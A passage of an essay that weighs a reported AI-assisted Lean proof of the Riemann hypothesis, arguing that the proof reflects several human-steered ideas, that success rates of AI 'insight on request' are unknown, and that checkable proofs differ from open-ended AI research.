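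It is less clear that the proof rests on a single insight. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a version where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion towards the end. That sounds more like a few ideas than one, with a person choosing the direction. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain a short idea, but other researchers can't use it until someone extracts it.

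Saying that AI produces insights "on request" may also overstate its reliability. Outsiders see the problems that AI has solved, but not how many others the companies tried or how much computing power the failures used, so they cannot calculate how often a request for an insight succeeds.

A proof doesn't make anything run faster. Some programs for recognizing primes are guaranteed to be correct only if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Proving it would supply the guarantee, but the programs would take just as long to run. Mathematicians believed the hypothesis for generations without a proof, and programmers who needed it simply assumed it. A theorem also goes straight from unproved to proved, so there is no earlier trend for measuring the proof in years of progress.

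Checking a proof is also unusually easy. Lean either accepts every step or it doesn't, and independent mathematicians had confirmed the Riemann proof with several checkers by the next day. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a language model has to train one to test the idea, and may have to do so at large scale. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Algorithm design lies somewhere between the two. A new SAT solver or factoring program can be timed in hours, so those fields should be among the first where AI's ideas produce leaps. For the largest AI models, each test can take months and a great many chips.
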